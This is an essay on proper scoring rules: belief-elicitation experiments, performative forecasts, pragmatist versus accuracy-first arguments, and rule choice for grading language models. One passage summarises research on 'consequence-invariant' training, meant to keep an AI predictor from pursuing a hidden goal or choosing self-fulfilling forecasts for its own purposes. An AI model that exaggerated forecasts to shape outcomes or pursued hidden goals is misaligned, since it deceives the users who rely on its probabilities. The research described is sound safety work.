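Showing people the incentives made them less honest. False reports also tended towards 50% in the group with full information, but not in the group with the least. Another group did not see their chances of winning at the start, but saw them after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 20.0% in the first two rounds to 40.6% in the last two. One participant explained that staying at 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whatever happened.

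Confusion about combining chances explains some of this, since the calculator helped. But when Danz and colleagues offered 162 people the lotteries without asking for their beliefs, most didn't choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. Separately measured attitudes to risk didn't predict who would misreport.

The same pull towards 50% appeared when students had to work out a probability from balls drawn from the urn, and in a replication of a study on gender and competition. This makes it less likely that students just found it odd to be paid for repeating a number and would respond differently when asked for a real opinion. In the replication, among people who saw no payment numbers, men put their chance of winning a tournament about 15 percentage points higher than women with similar results did. Among those who saw the numbers, the gap was about 4 points and not statistically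 significant.

Earlier research had found that proper rules get better reports than improper ones, and that paying people to report their beliefs works better than not paying. The Pittsburgh result doesn't overturn this, but it suggests that people don't report honestly because of the small losses from misreporting. They reported more truthfully when told only that accuracy pays, and a strictly proper rule at least makes that claim true. The same three economists reviewed other experiments in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024) and concluded that the most popular methods of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful reports.

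### Forecasts that change the outcome

Even an ideal forecaster may have a reason to misreport if her forecast affects what happens. Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run, in which frightened depositors all withdraw their money at once. The forecast frightens some readers, so if the newspaper publishes x, the real chance of a run is 0.64 + 0.2x. Only a forecast of 80% is then correct once readers have seen it. But 80% is not the forecast with the lowest expected Brier penalty:

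| Published forecast | Real chance of a run | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.178 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.160 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.154 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.160 |

The forecaster does best by publishing 90%, although she knows that the chance of a run will then be 82%. If x is her forecast and f is the real chance, her expected penalty is f(1 − f) + (x − f)². Raising the forecast makes the run more likely and so easier to predict, which lowers the first term. The second term is the square of the gap between her forecast and the real chance, so it is tiny when the gap is small. A small exaggeration therefore lowers her expected penalty overall.

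Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that every strictly proper rule has this problem. For each rule, there are cases where the only self-consistent forecast isn't the best one to report. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best report short of complete certainty is almost never honest. They also generated random cases with five possible outcomes. In the 948 that their program finished, the average straight-line distance between the best report under the Brier rule and the real probabilities was 0.10.

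A different rule can help if the question has two possible outcomes and the forecast has limited influence. For any margin of error, some strictly proper rule keeps the best report within that margin. But such a rule must reward precision far more at some probabilities than at others. The paper describes paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

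There may also be several self-consistent forecasts. In another bank example from the paper, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would each be accurate if announced. The expected Brier penalty is 0.09 for 10% and 90%, and 0.24 for 60%. A forecaster who cares only about her score will therefore avoid 60%, but she has no reason to choose between 10% and 90%, even though the bank probably survives under only one of those two.

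Oesterheld and colleagues find that it works better to change what the forecaster optimizes. She should treat the current chance of a run as fixed and choose the best report for it, then repeat this as the chance changes. In the first bank example, publishing a forecast of 50% leads to a real chance of 74%. Publishing 74% leads to 78.8%, publishing 78.8% leads to 79.8%, and so on towards 80%. She never gets credit for making the run easier to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead proposes zero-sum competition between several predictors, so that making the outcome more predictable can't raise everyone's score.

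None of this is needed for a question that nobody acts on, which makes such questions the simplest case for incentive designers, though they are awkward for pragmatists. The forecast can't change the answer by influencing anyone's behaviour, and if the question is how many trees are in a forest, the answer is already fixed. The real chance stays the same whatever the forecaster reports, so the forecaster can't gain by exaggerating.

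The answer the grader uses must be independent of the forecaster's report. If nobody counts the trees and the grader fills in the answer key by asking the forecaster, her report affects her score through the answer key as well as directly, even though it has no effect on the forest.

### Predictors without an interest in their effects

For AI systems, training may be able to remove the incentive. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a model to estimate probabilities from a fixed set of data. The model's published answers never produce new training examples, and their effects never count as reward. They call this training consequence-invariant. The model can still predict that a forecast would cause a bank run, but training doesn't favour forecasts that cause one.

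The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about training, it is unlikely to produce a model whose use would cause serious harm through a hidden goal. The proof doesn't cover people misusing accurate predictions or mistakes caused by missing data. The paper also requires the data to distinguish facts from things people have claimed, but doesn't give a complete method for preparing such data.

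A predictor with no goals still needs a rule for choosing among several self-fulfilling answers. Some researchers have suggested predicting what would happen if nobody read the answer. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that this describes the wrong world, because someone will read it. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will see the reply. Answers of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be correct if given. A system that picks one is making a decision about her company, and it could learn to make such decisions for its own purposes.

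Heitzig proposes that the system report a set of probabilities, chosen by a fixed rule that leaves the system no discretion. The set is roughly the smallest one that stays correct however the reader narrows it down. Sets are harder to grade because proper scoring rules for them are difficult to design. But when the answer doesn't affect the outcome, the set contains only the ordinary probability, and the usual strictly proper rules apply.

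## Does the pragmatist argument survive when nothing is at stake?

If nobody acts on a question, the pragmatist has no practical losses to add up. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard therefore object that practical losses give us no reason to grade a credence with a strictly proper rule when no decision depends on it.

In their deliberately extreme example, you have jumped from a plane over Antarctica, naked and without a parachute, after taking a large dose of poison. In the ten seconds you have left, you could form an accurate credence about whether the number of giant sequoias in Muir Woods is even. You don't care about sequoias, aren't curious about the answer, and can't pass it on to anyone who might use it, so you are certain that nothing is at stake.

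In Levinstein's formula, m(q) = p(q) × E(W given q), where W is the stakes of a decision. If you are certain that W = 0, m is zero at every threshold, and the two penalties become

g₁(x) = ∫ from x to 1 of (1 − q) × 0 dq = 0

g₀(x) = ∫ from 0 to x of q × 0 dq = 0.

Someone with a credence of 0.7 now expects a penalty of zero whether they report 0.7, 0.2 or 1. The rule is still proper, because no report has a lower expected penalty than the honest one, but it isn't strictly proper, because all reports have the same expected penalty.

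Strictly speaking, W can't be zero in Levinstein's setup. He gives every threshold decision positive stakes, so m is zero only where Alice is certain she won't face a decision. This doesn't help him much, because in his terms the falling person is certain she won't face any decision about sequoias, and the integrals are the same.

Daoust and Côté-Bouchard conclude that there are alternatives to strictly proper rules when nothing is at stake. The formulas support only part of this. Setting m to zero in the pragmatist's rule produces a rule that favours no report over any other. It doesn't produce absolute or cubed distance, which would favour misreporting. Anyone who wants to grade the sequoia credence by cubed distance or the Brier rule therefore needs some other reason for that choice.

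The objection also affects a premise that Daoust and Côté-Bouchard don't discuss. Levinstein assumes that credences are coherent, on the grounds that incoherent people are open to Dutch books. But if you are certain that nobody will ever offer you a bet about sequoias, you can have a credence of 0.9 in "even" and 0.9 in "odd" without expecting to lose anything.

### A gap is enough

Daoust and Côté-Bouchard explain the condition in Schervish's theorem as requiring that m not be zero everywhere. Strict propriety requires more, because two credences get the same score whenever m is zero at all the thresholds between them, however important the decisions at other thresholds are.

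For example, suppose Alice's weights for decisions about rain are those of the Brier rule, except that she is certain she will never face a threshold between 0.6 and 0.8. If her credence in rain is 0.7, her expected penalties are:

| Credence she acts on | Brier rule | Brier rule with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.166 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.136 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.136 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.136 |
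| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.166 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.216 |

All credences from 0.6 to 0.8 tie, although rain matters to her a great deal. The problem is therefore not confined to pointless questions.

A gap can also hide differences in knowledge. Levinstein imagines that Alice trusts both Bob and Carol about her team's game. Carol will have a credence of either 0.8 or 0.2 that the team won, and Bob will have either 0.6 or 0.4. Under any strictly proper rule, Alice expects Carol to be more accurate. But if the only decisions Alice might face have thresholds above 0.8, neither Bob's credence nor Carol's would lead her to act, so she expects the same loss whichever she relies on.

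Levinstein's fire example, with its practically equivalent credences of one in a million and one in ten million, comes close to a real gap. To separate the two, someone would have to offer him a decision such as whether to insure a $500,000 house for 20 cents a year. That insurance is worth 50 cents at one in a million and 5 cents at one in ten million, but no insurer sells it. Levinstein calls the practical weight of these decisions negligible rather than zero, and the theorem depends on that difference because the rule is still strictly proper when the weight is negligible.

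### Could a decision still turn up?

Levinstein anticipated the problem and replied that Alice's rule stays strictly proper even if the possibility of facing a decision is very remote. He says that we are much more likely to bet on rain than on whether the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is odd, but the bet on sand is still possible.

Suppose Alice thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that someone will offer to sell her, at a random price, a ticket that pays $2 if the number of trees is even. Her expected loss in dollars is then a billionth of the Brier penalty. If she acts on 0.9 when her credence is 0.7, she still expects to lose an extra 0.04 billionths of a dollar.

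Daoust and Côté-Bouchard answer that the falling person doesn't leave the possibility open. According to orthodox Bayesians, a person's evidence consists of the statements she gives a credence of 1. If her evidence can include the fact that a truth is pointless, she can be certain that it is pointless. They think this happens often, and that anyone who says such certainty is irrational has to show why.

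A pragmatist might try to show this with regularity, the principle that nothing possible should get a credence of zero. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) explains that the principle has several versions, depending on whether "possible" means logically possible, metaphysically possible or something else. The logical version would forbid her certainty, because it is logically possible that a bookmaker is falling alongside her. A version that covered only the possibilities she hasn't ruled out would not help, because she has ruled out the bookmaker.

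One argument for regularity is that certainty is dogmatic, since ordinary updating on new evidence can never lower a credence of 1. Another is that someone who is certain of a statement should see nothing wrong with staking her house on it for nothing in return, even though she might lose the bet and can't gain from it. But regularity is controversial. *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* (2012) examines defences of it and argues that rationality doesn't require it.

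Pragmatists also can't easily rely on full regularity. In the continuous version of Levinstein's argument, each exact threshold has probability zero, although any of them could occur. Alice therefore violates regularity even without the sequoia example. A weaker principle, that every interval of thresholds has positive probability, would be enough for strict propriety. But the pragmatist would then have to explain why rationality requires this principle and not regularity.

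A more promising reply is to ask how often people are really certain that a question will never matter to them. You can only predict that nobody will ever ask you about the trees, and few people who call a question pointless would bet their house on such a prediction. If the falling person's certainty is rational, Levinstein's argument has exceptions, but they are probably rarer than Daoust and Côté-Bouchard suggest.

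### Is zero a harmless exception?

Suppose your practical loss is the Brier penalty multiplied by the stakes, s. If your credence is p but you act on a credence of x, you expect to lose s(x − p)² more than if you had acted on p. Acting on p therefore gives a lower expected loss than acting on any other credence as long as s is positive, even if it is only a billionth of a cent. If s is exactly zero, every credence gives the same expected loss.

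The exception for zero stakes looks like a technicality. If you had to choose which credence to act on before learning the stakes, you would choose p, because it is best for every positive s and ties with every other credence when s is zero.

However, someone who already knows that s is zero can't use this argument. The argument also makes the reason for strict propriety look stronger than it is. The cost of a wrong credence shrinks with the stakes, so other considerations outweigh it long before s reaches zero. Suppose rounding 0.7 up to 1 saves you effort worth a thousandth of a cent. The rounding costs 0.09s, so it is worthwhile whenever s is below about a ninetieth of a cent.

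When nothing is at stake, nobody loses anything by following a strictly proper rule. But if the only reason to follow the rule is practical, that reason is already weak for a great many questions on which the theorem holds.

### Decisions that won't arise

A pragmatist could instead grade a credence by the losses it would lead to if a decision did arise. Levinstein's framework allows this. He notes that, on some theories of conditional probability, the expected stakes of a decision are defined even when the probability of facing it is zero. The falling person can be certain that nobody will offer her a bet on the trees and still have a view about how much she would lose if somebody did.

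We judge other tools by how well they would work if we needed them. A smoke alarm in a house due for demolition this afternoon is a good alarm if it would go off in a fire, even though there is no longer any point in having one. Similarly, a credence of 0.7 might be good because it would guide someone well if they had to act on it.

But imagining stakes changes the pragmatist's claim. Levinstein values a credence by the loss its holder expects, and a loss she is certain she won't suffer is not an expected loss. With hypothetical stakes, we can judge whether the credence is good of its kind, but not whether it is worth having. That may be all a grader needs, since the question was whether "70%" is a good answer, not whether hearing it benefits anyone. Horowitz uses forced guesses in a similar way, but without imagining practical stakes, because the guesses aim only at truth.

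The pragmatist has to imagine a decision that carries no information about the trees. A real offer to bet could carry some, because the stranger making it may have counted them. The thresholds of the imagined decisions must also cover the whole range from 0 to 1. If we imagine only bets at even odds, we get the zero-one rule again.

This is a reasonable account of how to grade a credence, but it doesn't seem to me to refute Daoust and Côté-Bouchard, because they are asking what a credence is worth.

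### Letting accuracy break the ties

Another option is to rank credences by their practical losses and use accuracy only to break ties. Accuracy alone would then determine the ranking on the sequoia question. This option gives up Levinstein's starting point that all value is ultimately practical, although he allows that a purely epistemic defence of proper rules may yet succeed. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard could accept this ranking, because they say only that some truths have no practical value and leave open whether every true belief is valuable for its own sake.

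People care about some truths they will never use. Levinstein (2018), in *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory*, points out that Wikipedia has articles on medieval heresies and quasars, which seldom help the average reader decide anything. Researchers don't bother with the number of neutrons in the average cat. An accuracy-first philosopher can represent this difference in interest by multiplying the penalty for each statement by a fixed weight. A strictly proper rule remains strictly proper as long as the weight for cat neutrons is above zero, however small.

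But accuracy breaks ties correctly only if we measure it with the right rule. In the example with the gap, Alice's practical losses are the same for every credence from 0.6 to 0.8. If her credence is 0.7 and we break the tie by absolute distance from the truth, she expects to do best with 0.8. On the sequoia question, where every credence ties, she would expect to do best with 1.

The tie-breaker must therefore be proper, and Gibbard doubted that a concern for truth could guarantee this. Campbell-Moore and Levinstein's theorem doesn't provide that guarantee, because it assumes propriety. A pragmatist who uses accuracy to break ties must still justify propriety, which is the hardest problem for accuracy-first philosophers.

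### The comforting false belief

Daoust and Côté-Bouchard's other counterexample involves stakes of a different kind. Alice is very sick and will probably die, but believing that she will survive would comfort her greatly. They suggest that an inaccurate credence may then be best for her, since it doesn't lead her into any bad decision.

Suppose her evidence supports a credence of 0.1 that she will survive, her losses from decisions follow the Brier rule, and each additional 10 percentage points of credence gives her comfort worth 0.06. Apart from a constant, her expected cost from a credence of x is

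(x − 0.1)² − 0.6x,

which is lowest at x = 0.4. If no decision depends on her credence, the squared term disappears and she does best to be certain that she will live.

Once we count comfort, another credence does better than the one that fits her evidence, so the rule is improper. This failure differs from the one in the sequoia case, where all credences tie and the rule remains proper.

Levinstein sets such cases aside by assuming, for simplicity, that people don't value their beliefs in themselves. This is reasonable because how well a credence guides decisions is separate from how pleasant it is to have. Alice can agree that a credence of 0.1 would best guide her decisions about whether to write a will or try a risky treatment, and still wish her credence were 0.9.

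The example refutes the claim that a strictly proper rule measures everything practical about a credence, but not the narrower claim that it measures guidance value. Pragmatists can keep the narrower claim, but they then have to explain why a grader should care about guidance and ignore comfort.

### Whose stakes count for a language model?

Levinstein's argument and Daoust and Côté-Bouchard's are both about people who act on their own credences. When a language model outputs "70%", someone else usually acts on it. To apply either argument to a model, we have to decide whose losses go into m, which neither paper does.

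The model's own stakes are the least promising basis for the argument. A chatbot that answers a question about trees does nothing else with the answer, and may keep no record of it. A model that works as an agent does act on its credences, for example when it buys something, but the user bears most of the loss from a bad purchase. In training, the score itself is a stake, as proponents of the incentive-design view emphasize. But that can't justify a strictly proper rule, because every scoring rule creates such a stake. Training a model on absolute distance would make just as much depend on its answers, but would push it towards false certainty.

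The user is a better candidate. In Levinstein's account of how to evaluate other people's credences, Alice scores Bob's credences by how much she would expect to lose if she used them for her own decisions while keeping her own preferences. If we put a model in Bob's place and its user in Alice's, the user's possible decisions would determine m.

Levinstein distinguishes the value of adopting Bob's credences from the value of asking him a question. If Alice knows that Bob is always certain of falsehoods, she would do terribly by adopting his credences, but she can learn the truth by asking him and believing the opposite. Similarly, a user who knew exactly how a model exaggerates could correct its answers. Scoring the stated credence by the user's losses makes sense for users who take "70%" at face value.

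Daoust and Côté-Bouchard also seem to count other people's stakes. They stipulate that the falling person can't communicate with anyone and that her credence won't be useful to her "epistemic community". A similar case is hard to construct for a chatbot, because its answers normally reach somebody. But a user can still be certain that an answer has no practical use. She might ask about the redwoods to pass the time, knowing that she will tell nobody and soon forget the answer. In that case there are no practical losses for the rule to measure.

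### One rule for millions of questions

The model's developer doesn't know what this user knows, because a developer typically chooses one scoring rule for an enormous number of questions without knowing who will ask them or why. The next person to ask about the redwoods may be settling a bet or checking quiz answers.

Suppose there are 100 million apparently pointless questions, and each independently has one chance in a million of affecting a decision. The developer should expect about 100 of them to do so, and the chance that none will is less than one in 10⁴³. A strictly proper rule does no practical harm on the questions that really are pointless, because every answer has the same practical consequences, and it does some good on the others. So the developer has no practical reason to sort the questions and use a different rule for the pointless ones.

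This argument avoids the dispute about regularity, since it needs only ordinary uncertainty. There are several things to say against it, however.

A developer can be unsure which of many questions will matter and still be certain that some won't. For example, the developer might train a model to judge whether computer-generated numbers are prime, then check the answers by machine and delete them, so nobody will ever act on them. The developer may still want a strictly proper rule there, to avoid teaching the model a habit of exaggeration. But that reason depends on whether the habit would carry over to other kinds of questions, which is an empirical matter that Schervish's theorem doesn't cover.

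The pragmatist argument can fail even when somebody will act on an answer, because some differences in credence may not affect what they do. If an app shows its users only "likely" or "unlikely", depending on whether the model's credence is above one half, a credence of 0.7 has the same effect as a credence of 0.9. This is much less likely to happen with a chatbot that gives percentages to all sorts of people.

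An argument from the developer's stakes could also favour an improper rule. If confident answers sell more subscriptions, the extra revenue works like Alice's comfort, and the most profitable answer is more extreme than the model's credence. The argument for strict propriety works best if the developer chooses the rule but counts the users' losses, including losses on questions whose purpose the developer can't foresee.

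A developer who counts users' losses and gives more weight to the questions that turned out to matter risks making the scoring rule improper. Levinstein (2018) proves that no additive, differentiable and truth-directed rule can remain proper in general if the weight of one statement depends on whether another is true. In one of his examples, details of Lyndon Johnson's boyhood are worth knowing if he became president, but hardly worth knowing if he lost an early election and left politics. Levinstein is concerned with how much truths are worth knowing, but the mathematics also applies to practical stakes.

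Suppose a model has a credence of 0.5 that a bridge is unsafe. The developer will count the model's squared error three times as much if traffic on the bridge turns out to be heavy. Heavy traffic damages bridges, so the model gives it a probability of 80% if the bridge is unsafe and 20% if it is safe. The error will probably count for more if the bridge is unsafe, so the model's best report is 0.65. If the developer fixes the weight in advance, regardless of traffic, the best report is 0.5 again.

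## Which strictly proper rule, when no decision selects one?

A developer who decides to grade answers about redwoods with a strictly proper rule still has infinitely many to choose from. Under all of them, someone with a credence of 0.7 does best to report 0.7. The rules differ in how much worse the other reports are, and a pragmatist would choose among them by asking which decisions the credence might guide. If it won't guide any, the developer needs some other basis for choosing. The choice can change which of two imperfect forecasters gets the better grade and which mistakes a model learns to avoid.

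### Reversed rankings

Two forecasters give credences to ten statements, all of which turn out to be true. A gives 0.5 to each. B gives 0.99 to nine of them and 0.0001 to the tenth. Their average penalties are:

| | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.10 |

B does better under the Brier and spherical rules, and A does better under the logarithmic rule. B's one bad credence has a logarithmic penalty of 9.2, which is more than A's total of 6.9 for all ten statements. If that credence had been above about 0.0011, B would have done better under all three rules.

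The reversal occurs because the rules weight decision thresholds differently. Someone who relied on A would lose less than someone who relied on B in decisions with thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.5, but more in those with thresholds between 0.5 and 0.99. The logarithmic rule weights low thresholds so heavily that those below 0.01 account for more than half of B's extra losses in the lower range.

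The same analysis applies to Levinstein's baseball example, in which Alice should look up the pitcher under the Brier rule but try for the result under the logarithmic rule. Her expected penalties in single threshold decisions are:

| Threshold | Learning who is pitching | A 20% chance of learning the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.125 | 0.12 |
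| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Learning about the pitcher is better only for thresholds between about 0.31 and 0.69, but it is much better there. The Brier rule weights this middle range heavily enough for that advantage to outweigh the rest, but the logarithmic rule doesn't.

For the same reason, the choice of rule can affect which model training produces. Suppose half of a model's training questions are toss-ups, of which 50% are true, and half are long shots, of which 1% are true. One version of the model gives the toss-ups a credence of 0.5 and the long shots 0.05, so it is wrong only about the long shots. Another gives 0.6 and 0.01, so it is wrong only about the toss-ups. Under the Brier rule, the first version's error adds 0.0016 to its average penalty on the long shots, and the second version's error adds 0.01 to its average penalty on the toss-ups. Under the logarithmic rule, the first version's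 error adds 0.025 and the second's adds 0.020. A developer who keeps the version with the lower overall penalty will therefore keep the first under the Brier rule and the second under the logarithmic rule. If a version that gave 0.5 and 0.01 were available, it would have the lowest expected penalty under both rules.

### Equal weight, but on which scale?

The usual argument for the Brier rule is that it treats errors of the same size alike across the whole scale. A credence that is wrong by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the expected penalty, whether the right credence is 0.5 or 0.9. If we know nothing about which thresholds matter, giving them all equal weight seems fair.

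However, "equal" depends on how we measure the distance between thresholds. If we use the logarithm of the odds, 1% is as far from 10% as 50% is from about 92%, because each step multiplies the odds by eleven. Spreading the weight evenly on this scale gives m(q) = 1/(q(1 − q)), the weighting that produces the logarithmic rule. Ignorance about thresholds therefore doesn't favour the Brier rule unless we have a reason to measure distance in probabilities rather than log odds.

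The economist Reinhard Selten defended the Brier rule in 1998 without mentioning decisions. As Douven (2020) explains in *Scoring in context*, Selten proved that it is the only rule, apart from rescaled versions, that satisfies four conditions:

- The order in which we list the possible answers doesn't matter.
- Adding an answer with a credence of zero doesn't change the score.
- The rule is strictly proper.
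- If we grade one set of credences as though another were the true probabilities, swapping the two doesn't change the result.

The last condition excludes the logarithmic rule. Reporting 0.99 when the true chance is 0.5 adds 1.61 to the expected logarithmic penalty, while reporting 0.5 when the true chance is 0.99 adds only 0.64. The Brier rule adds 0.24 in both cases. But it is hard to see why the two errors must be equally bad, since near-certainty about a coin toss seems worse than doubt about something almost certain.

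Accuracy-first philosophers have also tried to single out the Brier rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew's conditions (2010) and D'Agostino and Sinigaglia's conditions both single it out. The later argument from the Calibration Test has a more plausible premise, but it allows every additive and continuous strictly proper rule and so leaves the choice open.

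Some of these philosophers think they can't leave the choice of rule open. Under each such rule, a person with incoherent credences has some coherent alternative that is sure to be more accurate, but the alternative may differ from rule to rule. If she hasn't adopted a rule, there may be no alternative that she must regard as better. Levinstein attributes this objection to Bronfman and Pettigrew, and doubts that it succeeds. He reports that most accuracy-first philosophers who want a single correct rule choose the Brier rule, while Joyce leans towards letting each person's values decide.

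### The probability of what happened

The logarithmic penalty depends only on the credence someone gave to the true answer. This property, called locality, makes a difference when a question has at least three possible answers. Douven imagines an election in which Charlotte beats Ashley and Bertrand. The table gives the credences of three colleagues and a fourth, Grace, who is added here. The Brier penalties are averages over the three candidates.

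| | Ashley | Bertrand | Charlotte | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| Emma | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| Frank | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| Grace | 0.58 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.87 |

Frank has a lower Brier penalty than David because he divided his remaining credence evenly between the losers. Defenders of the logarithmic rule ask why that even split should matter. Grace gave the winner a higher credence than anyone else, but she has the worst Brier penalty and would also come last under the spherical rule. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, concluded that the Brier and spherical rules rank forecasters worse than the logarithmic rule does.

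For questions with three or more possible answers, the logarithmic rule and its equivalent versions are the only strictly proper rules that are local, meaning that the score depends only on the credence in the true answer. Locality is a reason to use the logarithmic rule there. It doesn't favor any rule on a yes-or-no question, where every rule is local because the credence in the true answer fixes the credence in the false one.

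Another advantage of the logarithmic rule, which also doesn't depend on decisions, is that the total penalty is the same whether the grader asks one question or splits it into two. Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.7 to the number of redwoods being even, and 0.3 to its last digit being 4 if it is even. The model's credence that the last digit is 4 is therefore 0.21. If the last digit is 4, the logarithmic penalty is 1.56 for the single question and 0.36 + 1.20 = 1.56 for the two steps. This is convenient for language models, which build up an answer piece by piece. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) describes the logarithmic rule as widely used in language modelling.

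The choice of rule also affects how heavily errors about small probabilities are penalized. Suppose a flood has a 0.1% chance and a forecaster says 1%. Her error adds 0.00008 to her expected Brier penalty, the same as saying 50.9% for a fair coin. Under the logarithmic rule, the flood error adds about 40 times as much to the expected penalty as the coin error. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) treats the choice between the rules as a value judgement, and recommends the logarithmic rule for assessing predictions of extreme weather. It is less clear whether anyone should care about the difference between 0.1% and 1% on a question without stakes.

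### Infinite penalties

The drawback of this sensitivity is that logarithmic penalties have no upper limit. If a forecaster gives a credence of zero to one true statement, her average penalty is infinite, however well she did on a million others. Two forecasters who have each made this mistake once will always have the same average penalty, so the rule can't rank them.

Such severity has some justification, because someone who has ruled out a truth can't learn it by ordinary updating. But it is odd for one answer about whether a forest has an even number of trees to outweigh everything else a person believes.

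A grader can limit the damage by treating all credences below some minimum as equal to the minimum, but the minimum is another arbitrary choice. Suppose B had given the tenth statement a credence of zero. B's total logarithmic penalty would be 4.7 with a minimum of 0.01, which beats A, but 9.3 with a minimum of 0.0001, which loses to A. The limit also makes the rule proper but no longer strictly proper, because all reports below the minimum get the same score.

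Waghmare and Ziegel note that forecasting tournaments use different rules, with Good Judgment Open using the Brier rule and Metaculus the logarithmic rule.

### The spherical rule and bold mistakes

The spherical rule emphasizes thresholds near one half. This suits decisions like Levinstein's about rain, but it gives little reason to use the rule when nobody will act on the credence.

It also treats boldness differently. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) shows that the logarithmic rule favours errors towards more uncertainty and the spherical rule favours errors towards less, while the Brier rule is neutral. For example, if the right credence is 0.7, the following errors add these amounts to the expected penalty:

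| Report | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| 0.8 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.010 |

A pluralist who wants engineers to be cautious and stockbrokers to be bold could use the logarithmic rule for engineers and the spherical rule for stockbrokers.

### An empirical test

Douven and Marjieh (2026) approached the choice empirically. On the Lockean view of belief, a person believes a statement if her credence in it is above a threshold, such as 0.9. Douven and Marjieh used a large dataset of probability judgments to find out which scoring rule best predicts how accurate people's yes-or-no beliefs are at each threshold.

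The spherical rule did best at lower thresholds, and a rule called Power 3 did best at higher ones. The Brier and logarithmic rules were rarely best. Much of the rules' success came from rewarding calibration and sharpness (how close credences are to 0 or 1). The spherical and Brier rules also had some predictive power that these two qualities didn't explain.

Power 3 is probably the cube of the distance from the truth, which isn't proper. Another rule with an exponent of 3 is strictly proper, but on yes-or-no questions it ranks forecasters exactly as the Brier rule does, so it couldn't do better than Brier there. Cubed distance penalizes a credence of 0.95 in a falsehood about seven times as much as a credence of 0.5, compared with about four times under the Brier and logarithmic rules. This heavier penalty may be why it predicts mistakes at high thresholds, since a false belief at a threshold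 of 0.9 requires an error of at least 0.9.

If so, the result gives a developer little reason to train a model on Power 3. A measure can be good at predicting which people will have true beliefs and still lead them to the wrong credences when they try to improve their scores. The test also assumes a threshold for belief. Someone with no practical purpose can still set a threshold, but they have to justify choosing 0.6 rather than 0.9, for example, and the best rule depends on that choice.

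### Near misses

Douven argues in an earlier paper that the right rule varies with the context. Suppose David, Emma and Frank give the same credences as before, but about whether a student will get an A, a B or a C. The student gets a C. David now seems to have done best, because he gave 0.5 to a B, which is close to a C, while Emma gave 0.5 to an A. But the Brier and logarithmic rules still give them equal scores.

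We could try weighting each error by how far the answer is from the truth. Douven proves that any such version of the Brier rule is improper. In his example, if David repeatedly replaces his credences with the ones he expects to score best, he ends up after 442 steps with 0.083 for an A, 0.833 for a B and 0.083 for a C. Emma and Frank end up with the same numbers, although they started with different opinions.

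Douven calls this absurd as a way for people to assess themselves, but doesn't reject improper rules for every purpose. A television network could use one to compare weather forecasters' past predictions, as long as the forecasters didn't know about the rule when they made those predictions.

The ranked probability score takes account of near misses and is strictly proper. In this example, it averages the Brier penalties for two yes-or-no questions, whether the grade is an A and whether it is at least a B. David gets 0.185, Frank 0.225 and Emma 0.305.

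The ranked probability score would be a sensible way to grade a model that was asked how many redwoods there are, since 10,001 is nearly right if the number is 10,000. It doesn't help when the question is whether the number is even, because with only two possible answers there are no near misses and the score is the same as the Brier score.

### Plotting every threshold

A grader can sometimes avoid choosing a rule. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, recommend plotting each forecaster's average penalty at every threshold, in what they call a Murphy diagram. Proper rules are weighted averages of these threshold penalties, so a forecaster whose curve is never above another's does at least as well under every proper rule. In practice the grader has to check only a finite number of thresholds.

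For example, suppose two mushroom pickers, Bonnie and Clyde, each have credences about the same two mushrooms. Bonnie's are both 0.5, and Clyde's are 0.9 and 0.2. They do equally well at thresholds below 0.2 and above 0.9. At every threshold in between, Clyde makes no mistakes and Bonnie makes one, so Clyde scores better under every strictly proper rule.

Ehm and colleagues cite a theorem that explains when to expect such clear results. If two forecasters both make ideal use of their information, and one knows everything the other knows and more, the better informed one does at least as well under every proper rule. But real forecasters are rarely ideal, and often each knows something the other doesn't, so their curves may cross, as A's and B's do at 0.5.

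### Protecting every possible user

Another approach is to look for forecasts that serve any user reasonably well. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) begins by showing that a good Brier score can't guarantee this.

Suppose an event happens on half of all days. A forecaster says either 0% or 100% each day and is right 80% of the time, equally often in both directions. Her average Brier penalty is 0.20, which beats the 0.25 for always saying 50%. A gambler must bet each day. If he bets that the event will happen, he gains 0.9 if right and loses 0.1 if wrong. If he bets that it won't, he gains 0.1 if right and loses 0.9 if wrong. He should therefore bet on the event whenever its probability is above 10%. If he relies on the constant 50%, he always bets on the event and gains 0.4 a day on average. If he relies on the forecaster, he gains only 0.3. Kleinberg and colleagues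 prove that for every bounded proper rule, not just the Brier rule, a forecaster can match the base rate under that rule and still do much worse than the base rate under another.

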